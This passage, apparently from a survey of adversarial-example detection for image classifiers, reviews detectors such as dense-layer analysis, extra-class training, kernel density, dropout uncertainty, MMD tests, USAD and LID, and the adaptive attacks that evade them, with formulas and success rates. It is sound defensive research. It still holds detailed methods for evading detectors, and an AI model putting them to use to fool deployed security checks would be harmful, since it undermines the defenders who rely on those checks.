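**Dense Layer Analysis**, by Sperl and colleagues, examines the activations in a classifier's dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. It uses a second network, trained to distinguish the activations produced by ordinary images from those produced by adversarial ones. The activations are a differentiable function of the pixels, so an attacker can compute a gradient through both networks.

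The **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector**, by Tian and colleagues, compares the outputs of two classifiers. The second has the same structure as the first, plus an initial layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine detail, and reweights the parts. Tian and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples tend to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes, where a small shift of the boundary would change the prediction. The detector therefore looks for differences between the two outputs. To fool both the classifier and the detector, an attacker has to make the two classifiers give similar outputs for the same wrong label.

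The third detector, by Liu and colleagues, borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It uses statistics called **SPAM features**, which describe how neighbouring pixels depend on each other. In a row of pixels with values 10, 12, 13 and 13, subtracting from each pixel the one to its right gives differences of −2, −1 and 0. SPAM records how often one difference follows another, for differences between −3 and 3, in eight directions. An adversarial perturbation disturbs these patterns, and a classifier trained on the features can detect the change.

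Bryniarski and colleagues obtained the code and trained models for the first two detectors from their designers. They reimplemented the SPAM detector because the original was in MATLAB and difficult to use. The original classifies the features with an ensemble of simple classifiers that has no useful gradient, so they used a three-layer neural network instead. They also had to replace the counting of pixel differences with a differentiable approximation. Their result is therefore more direct evidence about whether SPAM features can reliably reveal adversarial examples than about the exact system Liu and colleagues built. They did not test the original paper's second, more complex set of features, which they expected to add little.

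All the attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong label, and the attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector. The two L∞ budgets were 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and 0.031 (8/255), where 255 is the number of steps between black and white. The SPAM test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. SR@5 and SR@50 are the attack success rates at detector false positive rates of 5% and 50%.

| Detector | Originally reported attack success | Attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
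|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13% | Selective | 83.0% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| | | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | At most 9% | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| | | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| SPAM features | 3% | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54.0% | 100% | 62.0% |

At the larger budget, which is more common in CIFAR-10 research, every attack succeeded on every image at a 5% false positive rate. The detectors provided some protection only when the budget was very small or the defender rejected half of all ordinary images.

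Selective descent beat orthogonal descent on Dense Layer Analysis by a wide margin, although the orthogonal method was meant to improve on it. Bryniarski and colleagues do not explain why. The two gradients may have pointed in nearly opposite directions, which would let the orthogonal attack make very little progress. A tester who had run only the orthogonal attack at the smaller budget would have concluded that the detector stopped more than 60% of attacks, when it stopped at most 17%.

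The SPAM detector processed only about one image per second, which was too slow to run both attacks, so Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack. They found it hard to push an attacked image's score below that of the original image, and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5. This helps explain the modest SR@50, because a detector that rejects half of all ordinary images will also reject about half of the adversarial images if their scores are distributed the same way.

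The originally reported figures are not a fair baseline for the new attacks. Sperl and colleagues had used five existing attacks and Liu and colleagues four, so some of the increase probably comes simply from targeting the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues also did not compare their methods with a carefully tuned weighted sum on these three detectors. Their experiments are strong evidence that the detectors fail, but don't show how much of the attacks' success came from avoiding wasted perturbation.

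They also warned other researchers against applying the two attacks blindly to new detectors. Researchers may be tempted to do this because automated attack tools made for classifiers are difficult to apply to detectors. Tramèr notes that detectors also lack the strong benchmarks and long-standing baselines that robust classifiers have.

### Training a detector on joint attacks

One response is to train the detector on the attacks that defeat it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) first trained six detector architectures to recognise PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes from ImageNet, all six had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD with an L∞ perturbation limit of 16/255. Under selective and orthogonal attacks, the AUC of most detectors fell to 0.00, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

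Lapid and colleagues then retrained the detectors on orthogonal attacks, generating new examples as each detector changed, without changing the classifier. Retraining reduced the average SR@5 from between 84% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the attack, to 2% or less.

Other results in the same paper cast doubt on those figures. When Lapid and colleagues reduced the budget, the attacks generally became more successful, with an SR@5 of up to 17%. A smaller budget should never help the attacker, because a larger one allows all the same changes. At 16/255, the attacks must have missed examples that they had found at smaller budgets. The attacker's loss also stopped falling after a few steps and stayed high. Lapid and colleagues took this as a sign of resilience, but it would also happen if the search had got stuck.

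## Detector networks and an extra class for adversarial inputs

The most direct way to build a detector is to generate many adversarial examples and train a neural network to tell them from ordinary images. Three of the first ten detectors worked this way. They differ mainly in whether the detecting network is part of the classifier, separate from it, or attached to its inner layers.

### Three designs from 2017

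In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues built the detector into the classifier by adding one more class. They trained an ordinary classifier and used the fast gradient sign method and JSMA to make adversarial examples from its training images. They then trained a new classifier on both sets, with every adversarial example labelled as the extra class. Each training batch was two-thirds ordinary images and one-third adversarial. For MNIST, the new classifier has eleven outputs and rejects an image when the eleventh is the highest.

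The argument for the design is that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. At most, this shows that the two groups differ overall. A single image may still be hard to assign to either group, and the adversarial group changes whenever the attack changes.

Grosse and colleagues ran new attacks on the finished classifier, using only the same two methods. On MNIST, the classifier rejected at least 99.7% of fast gradient sign examples with ε of 0.2 or more, and 84% of JSMA examples. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The design did much worse on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps to be classified as malware or harmless. The fast gradient sign method still succeeded about 92% of the time, as it had before the extra class was added. JSMA also still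 succeeded, but it had to change up to 5.8 features of an app on average instead of 2.3.

The fast gradient sign method is a poor test of an extra class because it pushes an image away from its correct label without targeting any other class, so the image can end up in the rejection class. JSMA was set to target the most likely wrong digit, which may be why more of its examples evaded rejection.

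Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to label images as ordinary or adversarial. It recognised at least 99% of both kinds of image on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it depended heavily on the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.03 caught almost all examples with that ε or a larger one, but only 0.3% of those with ε = 0.01. Detectors trained on fast gradient sign examples also did badly on JSMA examples, and vice versa, although training on both kinds brought accuracy back above 99%.

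Grosse and colleagues also found that detection failed to transfer between attacks, but only in one direction. Their MNIST classifier trained on fast gradient sign examples rejected 9.6% of JSMA examples, while one trained on JSMA examples rejected 96.6% of fast gradient sign examples at ε = 0.275.

Gong and colleagues also tried to fool their detector by altering images a second time, using the detector's gradients. None of the adversarial images passed as ordinary, but the detector classified nearly all the ordinary images as adversarial. They concluded that the detector was robust, and that the false alarms were not a problem because the aim was to block adversarial inputs. But false alarms do matter if an attacker only wants to stop the system from working. The detector's success at catching adversarial images also depended on the attack, since a stronger one later evaded it every time.

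The third design, by Metzen and colleagues, attaches the detecting network to the classifier's inner layers, so its input is activations instead of pixels. Dense Layer Analysis later used the same idea. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen's detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier, connected it to the output of an early block of layers, and trained it the same way as Gong's network.

### What stronger attacks did to them

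For the zero-knowledge test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained the first two detectors on examples from the C&W attack, the same attack used in the test. The extra class caught 98.5% of new C&W examples, and the classifier labeled about half of the rest correctly. The separate network caught 98%. Training on untargeted examples was enough to detect targeted ones.

On CIFAR-10, however, the same two designs had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of C&W examples, although Gong and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection of fast gradient sign examples on that dataset. Metzen's design caught 81% of C&W examples with 28% false positives. Carlini and Wagner found it very difficult to train, despite trying several optimisers, settings and starting weights, so a better-trained copy might do somewhat better.

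A perfect-knowledge attacker needs no new loss function for the extra class. Rejection is one of the new classifier's classes, so a targeted C&W attack on that classifier avoids it along with every other class except the target. For the other two designs, Carlini and Wagner used their combined function G. The attacks succeeded on every MNIST image and completely defeated Metzen's detector on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much more the attacker had to change an image.

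| Design | Dataset | Mean L₂ distance without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

Metzen's detector has the largest relative increase in distance, but the distances on CIFAR-10 are tiny. Changing every colour value in the image by about one of the 255 steps between black and white gives an L₂ distance of 0.227. On CIFAR-10, the first two designs raised the distance by less than 5%.

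Secrecy added little. In Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge test, examples made for one copy of the extra-class design fooled the other copy 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3. Against classifiers with no extra class, the same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1. Between two copies of Metzen's detector, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred. High-confidence examples raised this to 98%, with changes 28% larger. (They give these two figures for MNIST, although Metzen's detector was meant for CIFAR-10.)

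Carlini and Wagner judged detector networks the least effective of all the approaches they studied. A detector network is itself a classifier and has the same weakness to small, well-chosen changes to its input as the classifier it protects.

### Training against attacks on the detector

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues proposed training a detector on attacks against itself, according to *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019). Lapid and colleagues also did this in 2024. Carlini and Wagner attacked a copy of Metzen's detector trained on ordinary adversarial examples, so their result does not test the version trained on attacks against itself.

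Yin and colleagues extended the idea by using one detector per class. If the classifier labels an image as a cat, the cat detector checks whether the image is a natural member of that class. To pass off a truck as a cat, an attacker must get the classifier to label the image as a cat and the cat detector to accept it.

Training the cat detector on this joint attack would bring back the problem of balancing two conditions. Yin and colleagues avoid it by dropping the condition on the classifier. The detector hₖ for class k minimises

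E over x outside class k [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + E over x in class k [ loss(hₖ(x), 1) ]

where δ is the change to the image, 1 means natural and 0 means adversarial. The first term takes trucks, dogs and so on, and looks for the change that makes each most acceptable to the cat detector, whatever the classifier makes of it. An attacker who must also fool the classifier can choose only from a subset of these changes, so the worst case in training is at least as bad as the worst joint attack. The second term uses unaltered cats. The method is called asymmetrical because it alters only the images from outside the class.

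Yin and colleagues describe this as a performance guarantee against attackers with a limited budget. The guarantee would hold, at least on the training images, if the search always found the worst change. But they search with PGD, which can miss it, so the guarantee covers only the changes that PGD finds. The search was also sensitive to its settings, and the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier did not make these detectors robust.

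They attacked the finished system, first with stronger versions of the training attack and then with joint attacks. They tried Carlini and Wagner's combined function, but it worked badly because the search got stuck at points where the classifier's label kept switching while the detector firmly rejected the image. They replaced it with what is essentially selective gradient descent, two years before Bryniarski and colleagues published the method under that name.

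Yin and colleagues report that their best models raised the mean L₂ distance of adversarial examples from 3.68 to 5.65 on MNIST and from 1.1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The lower figures match those for the randomised detector that Carlini and Wagner had found hardest to evade. However, the reliability of these distances depends on the strength of the attack used to measure them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined and bypassed thirteen defenses, including Yin and colleagues' asymmetrical adversarial training.

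Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, needs no separate detector. During training, PGD searches for altered images that the network mislabels with high confidence. The network learns to spread its probabilities more evenly across the classes as the change to an image grows. At the largest allowed change, it should give every class the same probability (10% each for ten digits). After training, the system rejects any input whose top probability is too low.

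This makes the system unusually simple to attack. An attacker only has to raise the probability of a wrong class until it passes the threshold. That meets both conditions at once, so there is no weight λ to choose. Chen and colleagues' CCAT results come from fresh attacks on trained networks.

Lapid and colleagues, who call their retraining method RADAR, also attacked the finished detectors afresh, with the doubtful results described earlier.

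### A verifier trained on joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a second classifier, the verifier, to check the first. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, and only the verifier's weights change after that. The classifier labels each image, and the image's score is one minus the probability the verifier gives that label. If the classifier returns "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

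The training examples come from a joint attack. For an image with correct label y, it chooses a wrong label r and searches within an L∞ budget of 8/255 for an altered image u that minimises

loss(classifier(u), r) − loss(verifier(u), y) + 0.05 · S(u, r)

The first term makes the classifier return r. The second makes the verifier fail to predict the correct label. The third, S(u, r), uses what Vashagh and Razavi-Far call activation signatures. For each class, they pick up to 256 activations in the classifier's late layers that best distinguish genuine members from adversarial examples aimed at that class. S(u, r) is small when u's activations resemble those of a genuine member of class r. The verifier learns to give the resulting adversarial images their original labels while staying close to the classifier's output on ordinary images. The signatures are used only during training.

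Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran four joint attacks on each finished verifier. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks on classifiers, and here they used its results as starting points for a joint PGD attack. STL-10 is another set of object photographs, with fewer labeled images. The table gives the share of successful targeted examples that the detector accepted.

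| Dataset | PGD (L∞) | APGD (L∞) | AutoAttack, then PGD (L∞) | C&W-style (L₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The three L∞ attacks give similar results, possibly because they all come near the worst case. But they are similar methods, and two of them end with the same kind of PGD search, so they could also all miss the same adversarial examples. The L₂ attack did much worse on STL-10 than on the other datasets. If the verifier worked on full-size STL-10 images (96×96 pixels), this may be partly because the same L₂ budget would allow a smaller change to each pixel.

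The verifier accepted more than half of the L∞ examples but still did far better than four simpler detectors, which relied on the classifier's confidence or activations and accepted 97% to 100% of examples when attacked directly. Its advantage came from training on joint attacks. On CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share of examples accepted from 53.8% to 99.8% and cut the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0%.

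The signatures did not help detection. Without them, the CIFAR-10 verifier accepted fewer PGD examples (51.1% instead of 57.2%) and had a higher AUC (83.2% instead of 79.1%). The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images, but only to 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. Without the signatures, the detector is a second classifier trained to resist attacks, and it flags an input when the two classifiers disagree. Its strength comes from robust classification, and it loses accuracy much as robust classifiers do.

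### Moving a detector to another classifier

A detector that reads inner layers stops working when its owner replaces the classifier, because the new network's activations have different meanings. *GraphRectify* addresses this problem. Its detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier, converts each into a list of 128 numbers, and compares the four lists with one another. A small network uses the lists and their similarities to estimate the probability that the image is adversarial. When the classifier changes, this small network stays fixed, and training adjusts only the conversion step and a small correction that brings the new classifier's numbers closer to a form the old detector can use. The old classifier has to keep running to guide the correction, so every image passes through both classifiers.

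The old detector had an AUC of only 0.30 on new classifiers without adjustment. After adjustment, it averaged 0.877 under joint attacks, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. Training from scratch worked better when only 1% of the training data was available (0.789 against 0.764).

These figures are better evidence for reusing a detector than for its robustness. The joint attacks maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss, each with a fixed weight of 1, so they can waste perturbation on making the classifier more wrong while the detector still rejects the image.

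The results are consistent with such waste. An attack that optimizes the right objective should not become easier to detect as it takes more steps, but the detector's AUC rose from 0.836 under the single-step fast gradient sign method to 0.874 under 20 steps of PGD and 0.912 under a 100-step attack similar to APGD.

The verifier experiments give another reason for doubt. *GraphRectify* trains its detector only on PGD examples made against the classifier. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed joint attacks from the verifier's training, its AUC fell almost to zero. The AUC of a simple activation-based detector on CIFAR-10 also fell almost to zero when they attacked it directly. GraphRectify's detector has a different design and could be more robust, but a weaker attack would explain the gap just as well. Repeating the test with several weights, or with selective gradient descent, would help show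 which explanation is correct.

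## Statistical tests, kernel density and model uncertainty

Detector networks are trained on adversarial examples, and they tend to recognize only the attack that produced those examples. Other early detectors relied on a statistic that ordinary images share and rejected inputs that departed from it. These detectors are less likely to depend on the artifacts of a particular attack, but the statistic they use may hold only for the dataset on which it was found.

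### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, called components, along which a set of images varies, and ranks them from most variation to least. MNIST images have 784 components, one per pixel. The first few describe the broad shapes of the digits, and the last describe patterns that hardly occur in the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial examples have unusually large values on the last components.

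Carlini and Wagner got the same result on MNIST with the C&W attack and looked for the cause. MNIST's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. The late principal components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. The C&W attack slightly changes the border pixels along with the rest, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was blank. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images on that dataset.

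Bhagoji and colleagues used the same idea to restrict the classifier, training it on only the first K principal components so that changes to the others have no effect. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, with K from 9 to 784. The attack needed changes nearly three times as large when the classifier used 25 components as when it used all 784. But PCA discards the layout of the pixels, so the design requires a plain, fully connected network instead of a convolutional one, the standard design for images. Even the best of the 26 was easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network. Carlini and Wagner also tried converting the first K components back into an image and giving that to a convolutional network, but this added no robustness. Attacks on these restricted classifiers change only the early components, so they also evade a detector that inspects the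 late ones.

Li and Li applied PCA to the activations of the classifier's inner layers. A linear classifier checks the components from each layer in turn, and the system accepts an image only if it passes every check. On ImageNet, against an early attack, the first check caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on C&W examples for smaller datasets. The first check then caught 62% with 37% false positives on MNIST, and 56% with 40% false positives on CIFAR-10. False positives accumulate over the checks, and the full sequence rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

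### Comparing two sets of images

Grosse and colleagues, who proposed the extra class for adversarial inputs, also considered the problem of deciding whether a set of images is all ordinary or all adversarial, given another set known to be ordinary. This is easier than judging a single image, because a difference too small to notice in one image might become clear over a hundred.

Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are random ordinary images and y and y′ are random images from the suspect distribution,

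MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. When both sets come from the same distribution, pairs between the sets are as similar on average as pairs within them, so the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly as the distance between two images grows, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

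An MMD estimate from a limited number of images is rarely zero, so the defender needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. A permutation test pools the two sets, shuffles the images, splits them into two new sets of the original sizes and calculates the MMD again. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an MMD at least as large as the original. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles do so, the p-value is 0.02. A defender who rejects sets with p-values below 0.05 will wrongly reject about 5% of ordinary sets.

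The test failed to detect the C&W attack, even when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the test on 100 adversarial MNIST images, the p-value stayed above 0.05. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with 10,000 images, the size of the whole test set. The test is guaranteed to detect adversarial images only when it has enough of them, and a C&W perturbation on CIFAR-10 is tiny compared with the usual differences between two photographs.

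A set-level test also cannot identify which images are adversarial, which is one reason Grosse and colleagues added the extra class. The test is burdensome too, because it needs a whole set of examples, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) puts at 50 to 100 or more from each attack and class.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that scores one image at a time. It uses the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Let h(x) be those activations, t the label that the classifier gives x, and Xₜ the training images with that label. The score is

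KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in Xₜ

where σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. The detector rejects x if the score is below a threshold. (Carlini and Wagner's printed formula omits the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the images farthest from the training data.)

Suppose σ = 1 and a class has three training images. An input at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from them scores (0.779 + 0.368 + 0.018)/3, or about 0.39. An input at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 scores about 0.007.

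On MNIST, the detector caught C&W examples made without knowledge of it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples scored higher than their originals 80% of the time. In those cases, any threshold that rejects the adversarial image also rejects the original. Evidently, an adversarial image can be closer to the training images of its new class than the original was to those of its own class.

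To evade the detector on MNIST, they added a second penalty to the C&W attack and minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

ℓ is the usual C&W term for the target label, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty is zero once the altered image scores higher than half of the training images, which is higher than any reasonable threshold requires. The logarithm keeps the penalty in a manageable range, turning the two example scores above into about 0.9 and 5.

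Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two phases. They first ran the ordinary C&W attack, which typically produced an image that the classifier gave the target label but the detector rejected. They then minimised the full expression starting from that image, with a separate constant c.

The attack worked, but the mean L₂ distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. Hiding the training data gave no extra protection. When the defender's detector used 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack succeeded at the same distance.

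Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector works on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the training examples closest to it. Earlier work had found a very similar classifier hard to attack on MNIST.

### Uncertainty under dropout

Feinman and colleagues' second detector is the randomised one on which Carlini and Wagner's combined function G failed. Its randomness comes from dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the network many times. They called the variation in the outputs Bayesian uncertainty because each random selection gives a slightly different network, and together these networks can represent the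 range of networks that fit the training data.

If Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, the uncertainty over L runs is

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

U equals the variance of each class's probability, added over all classes. Suppose two runs on a two-class problem give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.66. The average prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.58, so U is 0.08. If the two predictions were identical, U would be 0.

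Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. On MNIST, with a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and its false positive rate was under 1%. It caught 75% of C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

Their first adaptive attack used G with U(x) − τ in place of the detector's logit, where τ is the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples, because U depends on probabilities, which change very unevenly with the logits. With two classes, reducing the gap between their logits from 20 to 15 changes each probability by less than a millionth, while reducing it from 2 to 1 changes each by 15 percentage points. The gradient of U therefore varies enormously during the search, and no single constant c works throughout.

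The attack that reached 98% success left U out and summed the C&W losses of several networks, each with a fixed dropout selection. If enough of these networks classify the image as the target class, a newly drawn one probably will too. U is small when they all do so by a wide margin, because their probabilities for that class are then all close to 100% and vary little. Agreement on the label alone is not enough, since one network might give the target class 55% and another 99%.

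The changes had to be larger, though. The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1. This is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 5 of the 255 steps, and the change is still invisible.

Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken, because randomness removes most of the advantage an attacker usually gets from perfect knowledge. The attacker knows every weight but not which activations the defender will drop, and so needs an image that fools many versions of the network. Making an example that transfers to an unseen network is a similar problem, and on CIFAR-10 it takes changes about four times as large as usual. On MNIST, examples made against one copy of the system fooled a separately trained copy 90% of the time. Increasing the distance to 4.23, only 15% more than the white-box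 attack needed, raised this to 98%. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work, particularly if someone found a way to stop examples transferring.

*USAD* notes in its review of prior work that later detectors have also measured uncertainty by sampling the network's weights. In principle, the summed loss applies to these detectors too, because an attacker who knows how the defender samples the weights can draw several sets and attack them all. The changes to the input would need to be larger, by an amount that depends on how much the sampled networks disagree.

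### The discrepancy test with learned features

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the MMD test's failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to how earlier researchers had applied the test. They had used a Gaussian kernel, which is a poor measure of similarity between images, and had not tuned its width. They had also shuffled the images, which assumes that the images are independent. That assumption is false if an attacker makes several adversarial versions of one photograph.

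Gao and colleagues' replacement, SAMMD, multiplies a Gaussian kernel by a second term that compares activations from the classifier's penultimate layer. It uses half of the images to find the kernel settings that best separate the two sets, and runs the test on the other half. Instead of shuffling, it uses the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence between images. Gao and colleagues found that SAMMD detected six kinds of attack better than the alternatives they tried.

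They also tested adaptive attacks on a version of SAMMD with fixed kernel settings, arguing that an attacker cannot target the real kernel directly because the defender tunes it again for each suspect set. SAMMD still detected the attacked images. 89% of the images fooled the classifier when the attack minimised only the detector's statistic, but only 61% did when it also maximised the classifier's loss. Adding a reward for misclassification should not make it rarer, so the joint attack was probably poorly optimised.

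Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, built a stronger one, the statistical indistinguishability attack. It alters 250 images together and minimises

γ · MMD(guide images, altered images) + the sum of the classifier's losses for the target labels

The guide images are ordinary images that the classifier assigns to the target classes. The MMD compares activations in a chosen layer. The constant γ sets the weight on evading detection. The attack runs for 200 PGD steps with an L∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

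On CIFAR-10, SAMMD had detected every set of 30 ordinary PGD examples, but it detected only 1% of sets of 100 from the new attack, which is below its 5% false positive rate. The attack's first version matched activations only in the penultimate layer, and tests on most earlier layers still caught 80% to 100% of the sets. Kaya and colleagues then extended the attack to include the MMD for every layer. With γ = 32, 97% of the images received their target labels, and tests on individual layers caught at most 3% of sets of 100. Raising γ to 128 made detection even rarer but cut the attack's success rate to 58%.

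### USAD

*USAD* (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection) also compares two sets, but uses two measures related to uncertainty instead of the MMD. It argues that the MMD responds mainly to shifts in the features' average position, while attacks often change how widely the features spread.

The first measure, variance discrepancy (VD), uses a Gaussian kernel on the penultimate layer's activations to measure how similar two images are. The spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it. VD is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets. If the average similarity is 0.7 among ordinary images and 0.5 among suspect ones, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and VD is 0.04.

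The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), adds slight random noise to each image 200 times and records how the activations vary together. It then uses an MMD to compare these patterns between the sets. USAD combines VD and PCD, allowing for their correlation on ordinary images, and sets the threshold with a permutation test.

The table shows the share of adversarial sets that each test caught on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and a threshold meant to reject 5% of ordinary sets. The adaptive attack raises the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic.

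| Test | Attack | 10 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Adaptive | 18.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | PGD | 48.6% | 95.8% | 100% |
| | Adaptive | 38.8% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Adaptive | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

VD had a perfect score against ordinary PGD but the worst score against the adaptive attack. The combination did much better under adaptive attack, but that attack took only five steps and gave the detector's statistic a fixed weight of 1. Kaya and colleagues used 200 steps and searched for γ between 0 and 128. USAD's adaptive results may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the detector, and a longer attack that tried several weights would be a fairer test.

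An attacker can also evade a set-level test by mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, *USAD* caught 65% of sets of 50 in which 10% of the images were adversarial, and 96% of sets of 1,000. When 1% were adversarial, it caught only 7% of sets of 1,000, barely above the false positive rate. Halving the adversarial share roughly quadruples the amount of data needed for the same reliability, where that amount is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m suspect images. With the experiment's 100 reference images, raising m from 50 to 1,000 increases it only from 33 to 91.

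The test can also reject harmless sets, because it is sensitive to any difference from the reference images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of unaltered photographs in the same ten classes, VD flagged 9.8% of sets and PCD 7.8%, instead of the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised until each flagged only 1% of these sets, both still caught over 99% of ordinary PGD sets. Once USAD flags a set, the defender can rank its images by how much each contributed to the result, but the guaranteed false positive rate applies only to whole sets.

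## Distances between neighbours in feature space

A kernel density score measures how crowded the training images are around an input. Three detectors from 2018 use other information about an input's position in feature space: how the distances to its neighbours grow, how far it lies from the average of each class, and which labels its neighbours have.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around a point. If the points lie evenly along a line, doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in ten dimensions it grows 1,024-fold. In high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours therefore lie near the edge of the search region, at almost the same distance.

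Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) ]

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of their ratios to the largest distance are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. The average is −0.59, so LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and LID is about 12.5. Multiplying every distance by ten would change neither result, because LID depends only on the ratios.

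LID can therefore separate points that density cannot. In one example from Ma and colleagues, an adversarial point and an ordinary one have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but their LID estimates are 4.36 and 1.53 respectively. They argue that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image slightly off that surface. The altered image's neighbours then probably come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions.

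The detector computes LID at every layer of the classifier, using the nearest images in a random batch of 100 ordinary ones (the 20 nearest on CIFAR-10). Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these values, 26 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, into a probability that the image is adversarial. Ma and colleagues trained the regression to separate adversarial images from both ordinary images and images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes.

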